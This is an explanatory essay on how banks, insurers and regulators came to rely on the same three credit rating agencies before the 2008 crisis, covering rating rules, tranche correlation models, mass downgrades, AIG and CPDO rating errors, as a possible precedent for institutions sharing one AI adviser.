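# Shared reliance on credit rating agencies before 2008 as a precedent for institutions sharing one AI adviser

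## What credit ratings were and why so many institutions used the same ones

A credit rating is an agency's graded opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Grades run from AAA, the strongest, through AA, A, BBB and so on to D, which marks a debt already in default. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, three agencies, Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issued nearly all the widely used ratings. Banks, insurers, pension funds and their regulators relied largely on those ratings to judge the risk of American mortgage securities. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, many highly rated securities lost value, and these otherwise very different institutions had all underestimated the same risk.

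The episode is a case of shared reliance, in which many institutions base their decisions on the same outside source of judgment. It may be a precedent for AI advice, since banks, companies and public bodies may come to rely on one AI model, or on a few that closely resemble each other. How much we can learn from it depends on why the ratings failure spread so widely, which economists still disagree about. Much of their disagreement stems from what a rating measured, why the rules made institutions use ratings, and how banks built the rated securities.

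### What a rating measures

To judge whether a borrower will repay, a lender has to study the borrower's finances, past debts and collateral, and keep monitoring the borrower after making the loan. A large bank can do this work itself. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) explains that a small institution that buys bonds from hundreds of issuers usually cannot, so it turns to a third party that can spread the cost of the analysis over many customers. Sound borrowers also benefit, because a trusted outside opinion distinguishes them from weak ones.

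The three agencies measure slightly different things. An S&P rating expresses the probability that a lender will suffer some loss, while Moody's and Fitch's ratings also account for how large the loss would be. The agencies stress that their grades are a ranking, with no fixed default rate for each letter, but in practice people attached default rates to the letters using the agencies' own records. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch's historical estimates that corporate bonds have a 0.19 percent chance of defaulting over ten years if rated AAA, 3.74 percent if rated BBB, and 7.26 percent if rated BBB−, the lowest "investment grade" rating. Anything lower is "speculative," or junk. All ten investment grades fall between annual default rates of 0.02 and 0.75 percent, so distinguishing one from the next requires a very precise estimate.

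*The credit rating industry* (1994), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York article, found that ratings ranked borrowers correctly by risk, but that the same letter grade indicated different levels of risk in different years and at different agencies. Regulations at the time did not explicitly adjust for the differences between agencies.

A rating also omits the circumstances in which a default would occur. Coval and colleagues compare two extreme securities. A catastrophe bond defaults if a hurricane or earthquake strikes, whatever the state of the economy, and an investor with many holdings can absorb the loss. The other security defaults only when the stock market falls below a set level. Both can have the same probability of default and therefore the same rating, but an investor should demand a much higher return for holding the second because it fails when everything else in the portfolio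 is failing. More precise ratings would not solve this problem, because the rating scale does not cover the circumstances of default. A rating is also not an opinion on whether the price is fair or whether a buyer could be found quickly.

### From investors' manuals to issuers' fees

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, in a manual on American railroad bonds. Poor's Publishing Company followed in 1916, the Standard Statistics Company a few years later, and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard merged in 1941 to form S&P. These companies all began as publishers that sold business information to their readers. Investors bought the manuals because companies disclosed little about themselves before Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934.

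In the late 1960s and early 1970s the agencies switched from charging subscribers to charging issuers, the sellers of the bonds. White notes that nobody has thoroughly explored the reasons, but he offers two likely ones. High-speed photocopiers were spreading, and manuals were harder to sell when subscribers could copy them for friends. Issuers had also come to need ratings before banks and insurers would consider their bonds, so they were willing to pay. The issuer-pays model gave agencies a motive to please the sellers, and one rival explanation of the later failure rests on that conflict of interest. A less discussed effect is that once the issuer had paid, the agency released its rating to the public for free, so every investor could use the same opinion.

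The United States never had more than five general-purpose bond rating firms at one time, according to *The Credit Rating Industry*, a later industrial-organization analysis with the same title as the New York Fed article. In the early 2010s, seven smaller agencies had official recognition, but together they accounted for only about 3.5 percent of outstanding ratings. Moody's maintained ratings on almost a million bond issues in 2011 with roughly 1,250 analysts and supervisors, partly because one judgment about a government or a company can cover dozens of its bonds.

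Fixed-income analysts at securities firms also studied the same bonds, and independent advisory firms sold credit research, but the rules gave their opinions no formal role.

### How rules came to require ratings

The process began with American banks. In February 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of nationally chartered banks, barred banks from buying "distinctly or predominantly speculative" securities. A footnote referred them to "recognized rating manuals" to define those terms and, in doubtful cases, required support from at least two manuals.

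Bankers were unsure what this meant. Within two weeks George Harrison, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wrote to ask whether the manuals' ratings determined a bond's eligibility and, if so, which grades qualified. He doubted that such a test was wise, since banks often bought sound new bonds before any manual had rated them. The Cleveland reserve bank sent its own list of the lowest acceptable grade at each agency and asked for confirmation. That April, the secretary of the Federal Reserve Board circulated the answers in *Interpretation of Comptroller's Regulation re Investment Securities* (Morrill, 1936). The Comptroller, J. F. T. O'Connor, declined to approve any list. He wrote that he meant the manuals as an aid, chiefly for banks without the means to investigate an issuer, and that the lack of a rating did not disqualify a bond. If he named the eligible grades, bank officers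 might think their responsibility ended once a bond had one of them, and the rating service's judgment would replace their own.

Two years later the Comptroller of the Currency issued a revised regulation, in force from July 1938, that kept the ban on speculative securities but no longer mentioned manuals. White argues that this changed little, because in practice the agencies still decided what counted as "investment grade," and he says regulators had given private judgments the force of law. The 1936 letters support a more modest reading of the rule as written, in which ratings were convenient evidence but the bank still had the duty to judge. Examiners and bankers then came to treat the ratings as decisive, which O'Connor had wanted to avoid. The office later put ratings back into its written rules, where they stayed until a new regulation, OCC (2012), removed them from the definition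 of "investment grade."

Other regulators followed over the next decades. State insurance regulators built ratings into their rules on insurers' investments. Under the system they came to share, an insurer had to place each bond in one of six quality classes, and an accepted agency's rating determined the class automatically. Pension funds came next, after a 1974 federal law extended safety regulation to company plans. In 1989 the ban on owning bonds below investment grade, or junk bonds, was extended to savings institutions, known as thrifts (Congressional Research Service, *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*, 2010). The thrifts already held many junk bonds. They had to sell, and the junk-bond market slumped, a small early example of what can happen when one rating cutoff governs many portfolios.

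The SEC's 1975 change mattered most to the three agencies' position. The commission was revising its capital requirement for securities dealers, the rule on how much of their owners' money they must hold against their assets. It wanted dealers with riskier bonds to hold more, and ratings were a ready measure of risk. But the old phrase about "recognized" manuals was vague, and the commission feared that a bogus agency might sell AAA grades to anyone who paid. So it created a legal category, the "nationally recognized statistical rating organization," and immediately placed Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. Bank, insurance and pension regulators soon adopted the category in their own rules.

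The SEC's list of designated rating agencies was meant to keep out frauds, but it also kept out competitors. The SEC published no criteria for admission and gave no reasons for its decisions. A new agency without the designation could hardly interest regulated investors, and without them it could hardly interest issuers. The SEC admitted four more firms over the following 25 years, but they all merged with each other or with Fitch, and by the end of 2000 only the original three remained. Two more had joined by 2005, too late to change much before the crisis.

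In the early 1990s the SEC also used the recognized agencies' ratings when it required money market funds, which invest savers' cash in short-term debt, to hold mainly high-quality securities. By then even an investor with a capable research department had a reason to check the ratings, because they affected which bonds other institutions were allowed to buy, and so how easily the investor could sell.

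Regulators outside the United States also relied on ratings. The Joint Forum's *Stocktaking on the use of credit ratings* (2009), by an international group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, drew on answers from 26 authorities in 12 countries. Every jurisdiction that replied used ratings somewhere in its capital requirements. Most respondents had rules that named particular rating agencies, and all but one of those respondents mentioned Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Reliance varied, however. The European Union's insurance directives contained no provisions that relied on ratings, although some member states added them in national law.

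Much of the international reliance came through Basel II, the agreement on bank capital that the Basel Committee of bank supervisors developed from a 1999 proposal. Under its standardized approach, the outside rating of a borrower or security determined how much capital a bank had to hold against it. Basel II also used outside ratings in setting capital for securitizations. One reason, according to the Joint Forum, was that banks often lacked the statistical data to produce their own ratings. The agreement therefore relied on the agencies where their ratings were hardest to check independently. Its share of the blame is limited, however, because the European Union published the directives that put it into effect only in June 2006, when the American housing boom was ending.

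### What a rating was worth in capital

American banks already faced a similar incentive. In November 2001 the US banking agencies adopted what bankers call the recourse rule, which tied capital for securitizations to ratings. The usual requirement was 8 percent of an asset's value, and the rule multiplied this by a risk weight. A security with a AAA or AA rating had a weight of 20 percent, and one with an A rating had a weight of 50 percent. For a holding of $100 million the calculation runs:

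- AAA: $100 million × 20% × 8% = $1.6 million of capital
- A: $100 million × 50% × 8% = $4 million of capital

The Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* gives the same two capital charges, 1.6 percent for privately issued mortgage securities rated AA or better and 4 percent for lower-rated ones. Ordinary home mortgages also carried the 4 percent charge. A bank with $4 million of spare capital could therefore hold $100 million of mortgages or $250 million of AAA securities made from mortgages. If it swapped its own loans for AAA slices of a similar pool, it freed $2.4 million of capital for every $100 million swapped. The lower charge was reasonable if the slices were safer than the loans, and under the rule, only a rating agency's opinion on this counted.

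Capital rules cannot explain all of the demand, because investors who were not subject to them bought the same securities. The Mercatus Center attributes this to the agencies' good reputation for rating corporate and government bonds, which led buyers to trust their ratings of mortgage securities too. Buyers trusted those ratings even when the securities yielded more than corporate bonds with the same rating, a gap that might have made them suspicious.

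### How risky loans became AAA securities

A residential mortgage-backed security, or RMBS, pays its holders from a pool of hundreds or thousands of home loans. The first was issued in 1970, and for almost three decades nearly all of them came from the federal agency Ginnie Mae and the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These three issuers guaranteed the payments, so buyers did not need to study the borrowers. In the late 1990s, banks began to issue larger amounts of RMBS on their own, but they could not offer such a guarantee. Instead, they relied largely on a structure that protected some buyers from losses and a credit rating that certified this protection.

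The structure is divided into tranches, or slices. Junior tranches take losses first and senior tranches take them last. Coval and colleagues illustrate this with two bonds, but the example works equally well with loans. Each loan pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10 percent chance of defaulting. A bank pools the two loans and sells two tranches that promise $1 each. The junior tranche fails if either loan defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do.

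How often both default depends on the default correlation, ρ, which measures how strongly the defaults tend to happen together. It is 0 when the loans are independent and 1 when they always share the same fate. If p is the probability that one loan defaults, the probability that both do is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

The junior tranche fails whenever at least one loan defaults, which has a probability of 0.19 − 0.09ρ.

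| Default correlation ρ | Senior tranche defaults | Junior tranche defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two columns always add up to 20 percent because tranching doesn't remove any risk from the pool. It moves risk from the senior holder to the junior one, and a higher correlation moves it back. An analyst who assumes ρ is 0 when it is actually 0.5 can estimate each loan's risk correctly and still understate the senior tranche's risk by a factor of more than five.

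Junior tranches are hard to sell. One solution was to pool them and repeat the process, which produces a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a structured security whose pool often consists of tranches of other securities. Suppose a bank pools the junior tranches of two such pools, and all four loans default independently. Each junior tranche defaults with a probability of 19 percent. The senior tranche of the new CDO defaults only if both do, so its default probability is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6 percent. The bank has turned the two riskiest pieces into something that looks much safer than an ordinary loan. But if the two junior tranches always default together, the second round of pooling provides no protection, and the CDO's senior tranche defaults 19 percent of the time, almost twice as often as a single loan. The senior tranche becomes riskier than the underlying loans once the correlation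 between the two junior tranches passes about 0.42.

Real pools held many more assets, so Coval and colleagues also simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default over five years and a rating just below investment grade. The default correlation was 0.2 within each pool and zero between pools. A junior tranche took the first 6 percent of a pool's losses, a middle tranche took the next 6 percent, and a senior tranche took the rest. On these assumptions, the senior tranche, 88 percent of the pool, earned a AAA rating, and the middle tranche earned BBB−. The economists then pooled the 40 middle tranches and sliced them again in the same way. The new middle tranche also earned a AAA rating.

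Next they tested the ratings by changing the assumptions. When each bond's chance of default rose from 5 to 10 percent, the first-round senior tranche lost about 0.01 percent of its expected payoff. The second-round AAA middle tranche lost half, and its rating fell below the lowest grade on the scale. A rise to only 7.5 percent lowered its rating to the BBB range. Raising the correlation within the pools from 0.2 to 0.6 cut its expected payoff by a quarter and its rating to C. The parameters do not describe any actual market, and the top slice of the second round kept its AAA rating through each of these changes. Still, two securities with the same rating differed enormously in how much error they could withstand, and buyers could not see this difference from the ratings. The simulation also favored the securities by keeping defaults in different pools independent throughout.

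American mortgage pools were far from independent of one another, because many contained loans from the same regions and years and were exposed to the same fall in house prices. Subprime lending to borrowers with weak credit, the riskiest category, had grown from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there was little history from which to estimate how these loans would perform in a downturn. Re-securitization still spread. According to Moody's, the share of CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006. Some financial institutions added a further layer by setting up vehicles that issued short-term debt to buy CDO tranches. A good rating on the tranches led to a good rating on the debt, so a single misjudgment about mortgages could carry through several ratings.

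By mid-2007, about 37,000 structured securities in the United States had the top rating. About 60 percent of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bond issues, and Moody's was earning more from structured finance than from corporate bonds. The agencies used the same letter grades for both, but the work was different. They could rate corporate bonds one borrower at a time and ignore correlation, whereas a tranche's rating depended on how likely the underlying borrowers were to default together. All three agencies offered software for rating tranches, and Coval and colleagues report that the three packages used versions of the same method, known as a copula model. The model assigns each borrower a random number and counts a default when the number falls below a threshold. Its most popular form uses correlations between pairs of these numbers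 to determine how much borrowers default together. The agencies could still enter different estimates, but an investor who checked one agency's CDO rating against another's was comparing the results of closely related calculations.

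## The view that shared reliance turned rating errors into systemic failure

On one view, the ratings failure became a general crisis because so many institutions used the same ratings. When a bank or agency misjudges a security, the loss ordinarily stays with whoever made the mistake. Before 2008, banks, insurers and pension funds relied on three closely related rating methods, so a mistake in those methods caused losses at all of them at the same time, and many had little capital to absorb the losses.

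The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, an independent group of economists and lawyers who comment on American financial policy, made this argument early, in *Reliance on Third-Party Credit Ratings* (11 February 2008). The committee observed that many investors relied almost exclusively on the agencies, "thereby effectively outsourcing their due diligence." The major agencies used similar models and criteria, which limited how much independent information went into any rating. Because common models were likely to err in the same direction, the committee called them "a key source of systemic risk," meaning risk to the whole financial system. Critics were already saying that the agencies had misjudged almost the entire class of structured mortgage products.

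The committee was writing a month before the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed and seven months before Lehman Brothers did, but the agencies had already begun to downgrade mortgage securities, so it was not predicting the housing losses. It also found the same weakness in deposit insurance premiums, Basel II, and the standard credit score that lenders used to screen subprime borrowers. In each case, it argued, regulators or lenders had replaced competition and pricing with an outside certificate.

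The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crisis, concluded in January 2011 that it could not have happened without the rating agencies. The commission called their failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction." It found that investors had relied on ratings "often blindly," and that regulations required some of them to use ratings. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a multibillion-dollar position in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention."

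The Commission also blamed lenders, regulators, bank managers and heavy borrowing, and it denied that the crisis was the result of "computer models gone haywire." It claimed that the agencies were necessary to the crisis, but several other causes could have been necessary too. Rusch, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, notes that four members dissented from the majority's verdict.

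### Why a more accurate source can be more dangerous

Shared reliance could be sensible for each institution and still dangerous for all of them together. Suppose 101 institutions must each decide whether a security is safe. Each can do its own analysis and be right 70 percent of the time, with errors independent of the others'. Alternatively, all 101 can copy one outside source that is right 90 percent of the time.

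| | Each judges alone | All copy one source |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that err | about 30 | about 10 |
| Chance that a majority errs | about 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that all 101 err | practically zero | 1 in 10 |

An institution that switches to the shared source cuts its error rate from 30 to 10 percent, so its managers have good reason to switch, and a supervisor who examines institutions one at a time has good reason to approve. When all the institutions judge independently, about 30 are wrong in a typical case, but the majority is right more than 99.99 percent of the time. If they all copy the shared source, they are all wrong in 10 percent of cases and all right in the rest.

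Whether the tenth case outweighs the other nine depends on how harm grows with the number of institutions that err. If twice as many errors do twice as much harm, copying does a third as much harm on average as judging alone. Even if harm grows with the square of the number, the two are nearly equal, with copying averaging 1,020 units of harm and judging alone 939. Copying is clearly worse only if the system has something like a breaking point, which is plausible in finance. If 30 institutions buy a bad security, the other 71 can still lend to them or buy their assets, but if all 101 buy it, no sound institution is left to do so.

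Supporting this view therefore requires evidence that the institutions shared an error and that the financial system had such a breaking point. The example also assumes that institutions would err independently if they did not copy, but this is far from certain when they all study the same history of house prices.

### From one assumption to thousands of ratings

The shared error concerned house prices. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee noted that the agencies had based their ratings on past experience that did not adequately reflect a major housing downturn. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) points more specifically to the models' treatment of default correlation, which did not properly account for house prices falling together across the country. Such an error understates the risk of senior tranches, as the earlier tranche example showed.

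Some specialists had objected to the agencies' assumptions. In 2003 Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai, two veterans of the securities business, warned that practitioners' models ignored the link between particular economic shocks and each borrower's chance of default. Two years later, analysts at Wachovia Securities criticized S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt, which assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. They called the assumption "outdated and implausible" and suggested that it explained S&P's large share of that market.

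Benmelech and Dlugosz then examined the holdings of 534 CDOs, issued from 2005 to 2007, whose pools consisted of other structured securities. An average pool held about 150 securities worth around $1 billion, but most of its value depended on American mortgage lending from the same few years. Home equity securities, a category that included subprime mortgages, made up 55 percent of the average pool, other RMBS made up 15 percent, and tranches of other CDOs, themselves concentrated in housing, made up another 19 percent. About three quarters of the collateral came from 2005 and 2006.

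The rating methods had helped produce this concentration. The first CDOs of this kind, from 1999, held a mix of assets, including securities backed by aircraft and mutual fund fees. Moody's then used a diversity score, and CDO managers bought assets from several sectors to satisfy it. From 2003 the CDOs mainly held subprime RMBS and other CDOs, and in 2004 Moody's adopted a new method for many structured products. Arturo Cifuentes, a specialist in structured finance, told the Senate in 2008 that by a rough calculation the new assumptions looked more relaxed than the old ones, though he called this inconclusive.

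Treating a rating model as a source that errs at random, say one time in ten, understates the risk if issuers design securities to suit the model. In the CDO market, issuers knew the agencies' criteria and profited most where a pool of given quality could support the largest AAA tranche. They therefore had a reason to create more of whatever the agencies overrated. One lenient assumption about housing could then affect a large and growing share of new securities.

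The agencies seldom disagreed in a way that might have warned investors. Among the securities inside the 534 CDOs, S&P and Fitch gave the same initial rating to 81 percent of those that both rated, and S&P and Moody's agreed on 70 percent. The correlation between any two agencies' ratings was at least 0.96. A buyer who consulted a second agency therefore usually learned little. Agreement alone does not prove a shared mistake, because three accurate agencies would also agree.

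Benmelech and Dlugosz also asked whether additional ratings had protected buyers. In the raw data, agencies had downgraded 13 percent of securities with one rating by January 2008, compared with 16 percent of those with two and 22 percent of those with three. But riskier and more complex products may have needed more ratings. After the economists controlled for a security's type and issue date, securities with one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with more, which suggests that some issuers had picked the most lenient agency. Still, more than 80 percent of the securities had at least two ratings, and the economists doubted that this kind of shopping could explain the whole collapse.

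The scale of the downgrades is the best evidence for a shared error. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary report by the Commission's staff from June 2010. In those years Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, whereas only six private-sector US companies still had that rating in early 2010. The Commission found that by April 2010, Moody's had cut to junk 73 percent of the mortgage-backed securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

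Moody's made 986 downgrades of structured securities in 2006, 8,109 in 2007, and 36,880 in less than nine months of 2008. The average downgrade grew from 2.5 notches to 5.6, where one notch is the smallest step on the rating scale, such as from AA to AA−. By comparison, the corporate bonds that Moody's downgraded in the 2001–2002 recession fell by less than two notches on average. Securities rated AAA accounted for 31 percent of the 2008 downgrades.

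The rating errors were concentrated in housing, which limits how far this view applies. Moody's downgraded fewer than 10 percent of all its structured securities in 2007 or 2008, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. Securities backed by home equity loans or first mortgages accounted for roughly two thirds of the downgrades, while those backed by commercial property accounted for about 1 percent. The agencies had misjudged housing in the part of the market that was growing fastest, and re-securitization then multiplied the mistake.

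### One grade for two kinds of risk

Ratings also left out the circumstances in which a default would occur, and here bonds and tranches with the same grade differed greatly. Krahnen and Wilde (2009), in *CDOs and Systematic Risk*, measured the difference with a simulation. They gave each borrower a value V with two components:

V = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × ε

Y stands for the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and ε for the borrower's own luck. A borrower defaults if its value, V, falls below a threshold. ρ is the correlation between borrowers' values, and the default correlation follows from it. The larger ρ is, the more whether each borrower defaults depends on Y.

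The simulated pool contained 10,000 loans, each with a 7.63 percent chance of default over ten years, which matched a Moody's rating of Baa, the equivalent of BBB. With ρ set at 0.15, the economists ran the simulation 500,000 times and cut the pool into tranches whose chances of loss matched Moody's grades. The most senior tranche made up 79 percent of the pool and lost money in only 1.01 percent of the runs, which was low enough for the top grade.

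They then sorted the runs by the state of the economy. The senior tranche suffered almost all its losses in the worst 1 percent of economic conditions. A portfolio of ordinary corporate bonds with the same top grade suffered only 8.25 percent of its losses in those conditions. An investor who held the tranche would lose money very rarely, and nearly always when other investors were losing money too.

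Diversifying across issuers would not have helped much. Krahnen and Wilde compared tranches from two separate pools and found that tranches of equal rank had correlations close to one. In a large pool, the borrowers' individual risks average out, so whether a senior tranche fails depends only on the economy, which also affects every other pool. So a hundred institutions could each buy a different AAA tranche from a different bank and still be making almost the same bet. This result depends on a model in which one economic factor affects every loan, which is a reasonable approximation for national portfolios of American mortgages from the same few years.

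Finally, the economists kept the tranches as they were and changed the assumptions. When ρ rose from 0.15 to 0.3, the top-rated tranche fell to Baa. When each loan's chance of default rose from 7.63 to 19 percent, equivalent to lowering the loans' own rating by one letter grade, the tranche fell to Ba, which is junk. Yet a large senior tranche can become much more likely to suffer some loss without losing much of its value. In the original simulation, its losses averaged only about 5 percent when they occurred. A tranche could therefore lose its top rating long before its holder lost much money in repayments, and for an institution with little capital, the rating and the market price could matter before those losses did.

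### From downgrades to forced sales

The shared error could damage the financial system only if it affected institutions that could not wait for the mortgages to pay out. The Commission found that the firms that arranged CDOs, above all Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, increasingly kept the senior tranches. Other CDOs bought the middle tranches. The AAA label thus helped concentrate mortgage risk on the books of some of the largest banks, while many regulators and bankers believed securitization had spread it around the world.

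Those banks had little capital. By one measure the Commission used, the five big American investment banks had as much as $40 of assets for every dollar of capital in 2007. At that ratio, a 2.5 percent fall in asset values wipes out the capital. Some firms also depended on tens of billions of dollars of loans they had to renew every night, with subprime mortgage securities as collateral. A lender who began to doubt the collateral could ask for the money back the next morning.

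The agencies then downgraded securities in large batches. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime RMBS within a few days in July 2007. Moody's began downgrading CDOs in October. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs or put them on watch for downgrade. The subcommittee concluded that the mass downgrades helped cause the collapse of the market for subprime securities and set off sales of assets that had lost their investment-grade ratings.

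Downgrades then put several pressures on holders at once. Regulations or their own charters barred some investors from keeping securities rated below a certain grade. Banks also faced higher capital requirements. A cut of five notches, roughly the average in 2008, takes a security from AAA to A, which multiplied the requirement by two and a half under the American capital rule. Any fall in the security's price also reduced the capital a bank had to meet that requirement. The bank could raise new capital, which was difficult in a crisis, or sell assets. Each sale lowered the price at which the remaining holders had to value their own securities.

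By mid-2008, AAA securities issued in 2007 and backed by home mortgages were trading at half their face value, according to Heitfield (2017). In late July, Merrill Lynch sold more than $30 billion of CDOs for 22 cents on the dollar. By February 2009, financial institutions worldwide had reported $520 billion of write-downs, and CDOs built from other structured securities accounted for 42 percent of that. Benmelech and Dlugosz list losses on such CDOs at American, European and Asian banks and at insurers, as one would expect from shared reliance.

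The distribution of the losses fits this view less well. Citigroup wrote down $34.1 billion on these CDOs, Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion and UBS $21.9 billion. JP Morgan Chase wrote down $1.3 billion, and the same list has no such loss for Goldman Sachs. All five could consult the same ratings, so something besides the ratings determined how much each held. Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy turned the crisis into a panic, wrote down only $200 million. The Commission traced Lehman's weakness largely to property holdings and securities worth more than four times its capital.

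The Senate subcommittee may also have put too much blame on downgrades for the timing of the crisis. Ratings tend to change after the underlying risk has changed, as the Shadow Committee itself pointed out, and overnight lenders could react to market prices without waiting for an agency. Ratings probably did most of their damage earlier, when they led institutions to build up large positions with little capital behind them.

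*Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, raises a more serious difficulty for this view. Ospina and Uhlig tracked losses through the end of 2013 on mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee. Total losses were less than $350 billion, or about 6.5 percent of the securities' value before the crisis. Those rated AAA lost 2.3 percent on average, and subprime AAA securities did comparatively well. On this evidence, most AAA ratings of these securities were much less wrong than the downgrades implied, and improper ratings look like a weaker explanation of the crisis.

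Defenders of the shared-reliance view have two good replies. First, the study covers RMBS, but the heaviest write-downs came from CDOs, where a small error in the first round of pooling becomes a large one in the second. Second, a firm with $40 of assets per dollar of capital cannot survive a temporary 50 percent fall in the price of a large holding, even if the borrowers eventually repay nearly everything. However, the second reply also weakens their view, because it attributes much of the crisis to borrowing and short-term funding. With more capital, the same shared error might have caused disappointing returns and no crisis.

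### AIG

The insurer American International Group (AIG) is an example of the last steps of the process. An AIG subsidiary sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller receives regular fees and promises to cover the buyer's loss if a particular debt defaults. Banks bought this protection on the most senior CDO tranches. A payout looked unlikely, and no rule required AIG to set aside capital reserves for the contracts. According to the Commission, AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of the company's exposure.

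AIG's contracts insuring CDOs could require cash long before any tranche defaulted. Depending on the terms, AIG had to post collateral if the market value of the insured CDO fell far enough, if an agency downgraded the CDO, or if an agency downgraded AIG itself. As CDO prices fell through 2007 and 2008, buyers of the insurance demanded more and more cash. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three agencies cut AIG's rating, which entitled the buyers to still more. AIG could not raise the money. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion, and the government's total commitment eventually passed $180 billion. AIG's write-downs on CDOs came to $33.2 billion.

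A bank that bought protection on a CDO from AIG had relied on ratings twice, once for the CDO and once for AIG. Both safeguards depended on the American housing market, though they looked separate, so AIG weakened just when the banks needed it. AIG had also concentrated a risk that many banks thought they had given away, and officials rescued it because they feared that its collapse would spread losses through the financial system.

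AIG's case is strong evidence for the breaking point that the example of 101 institutions requires, but weaker evidence that copying alone created it. If AIG had sold the same contracts because of its own mistaken analysis, the collateral demands would have been just as large. The ratings added a common reason for AIG to sell the protection cheaply, for banks to accept it, and for both to think they were safe.

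### Errors without a housing crash

Constant proportion debt obligations, or CPDOs, show more clearly than mortgage securities how an error in a shared source can reach its users. With mortgage securities, it is hard to separate the agencies' mistakes from the widespread belief that house prices would not fall everywhere at once. CPDOs, which banks began to sell in 2006, contained no mortgages. They were leveraged bets that large companies would not default. A CPDO sold default protection worth up to about 15 times the investors' money. It increased its bets after losses, up to a limit, to recover the money, and stopped betting once it had earned enough to cover its promised payments. The first CPDOs had AAA ratings although they paid far more interest than most AAA debt.

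In May 2008 the *Financial Times* reported that a mistake in Moody's computer code had helped some constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs) get AAA ratings. Moody's staff had found and corrected the mistake in early 2007, but the products kept the top grade until January 2008. The SEC reported in 2010 that the mistake had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches. After the discovery, members of a Moody's rating committee had voted against a downgrade, partly because they worried about the agency's reputation. The SEC brought no case because the conduct had taken place in Europe, where its jurisdiction was uncertain.

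No investor could have found this mistake by studying the rating, and few could have rebuilt the model. A second opinion might even have reassured them, because S&P also rated CPDOs AAA, though its analysis had a different flaw.

Local councils in New South Wales, Australia, bought constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) notes that the Dutch bank ABN AMRO created and S&P rated AAA. The notes lost more than 90 percent of their value in 2008, and the councils sued. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012), Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court ruled that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that rating. S&P had accepted ABN AMRO's figure for the volatility of credit spreads, the extra interest that risky companies pay, without calculating it independently. The judge held that S&P owed a duty of care to the investors, who had no realistic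 way to check such a complicated product themselves. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2014.

The councils relied on S&P's rating, which S&P had based partly on a figure from the seller, ABN AMRO, so what looked like an independent check on the bank repeated one of its assumptions. But neither of these errors caused a systemic failure, because CPDOs were a small market and no large bank or insurer had built up positions in them comparable to those in mortgage CDOs. The councils lost their savings, but the damage was largely limited to the investors who had bought the notes.

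## The view that incentives, not trust, explain the failure

Critics have questioned both claims of the simplest shared-reliance view, that the agencies made honest mistakes and that buyers believed them. According to the issuer-pays explanation, the agencies inflated ratings to please the sellers who paid them, and the inflated ratings fooled the buyers. According to the buyer-demand explanation, many buyers knew or suspected that ratings were generous and welcomed this, because high ratings let them take risks that the rules would otherwise have forbidden or made costly. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, finds a similar division among the agencies' critics and sides with those who blame issuer-pays, but he adds that many investors wanted inflated ratings too.

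An inflated rating helps an issuer only if somebody pays more for the security because of it. Pagano and Volpin (2010), in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options*, give three situations in which this happens, and the buyer is deceived only in the first. Some buyers may be naive and take the rating at face value. Others may understand the risk but need highly rated securities to satisfy a regulation when such securities are scarce. Or the buyer may be a portfolio manager who gains from taking risks even when the security is overpriced for its risk.

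### How issuers could influence ratings

Issuers had been paying for ratings since about 1970, and corporate bond ratings did not fail in 2007 as mortgage ratings did, so issuer payment alone cannot explain the failure. Coffee attributes it to a change in the agencies' customers. When the agencies mainly rated corporate bonds, no client brought in more than 1 percent of their business, because even large companies borrowed only occasionally. Structured finance business came from a few investment banks that constantly brought new deals. In 2007, six banks handled just over half of American mortgage-backed securities, and twelve handled more than 80 percent. These banks could credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere. A former managing director at Moody's told a Senate committee that managers there understood that even a small loss of market share could cost them their jobs.

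An agency usually earned its fee only if the issuer went ahead with the rating, though it sometimes received a smaller sum for the work done. The issuer could therefore ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and drop the strictest, a practice known as rating shopping. CDO underwriters also had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked.

Ratings shopping can inflate published ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each independently have an equal chance of rating a security one notch too high, correctly, or one notch too low. If the issuer publishes only the highest of the three, the published rating is too high about 70 percent of the time.

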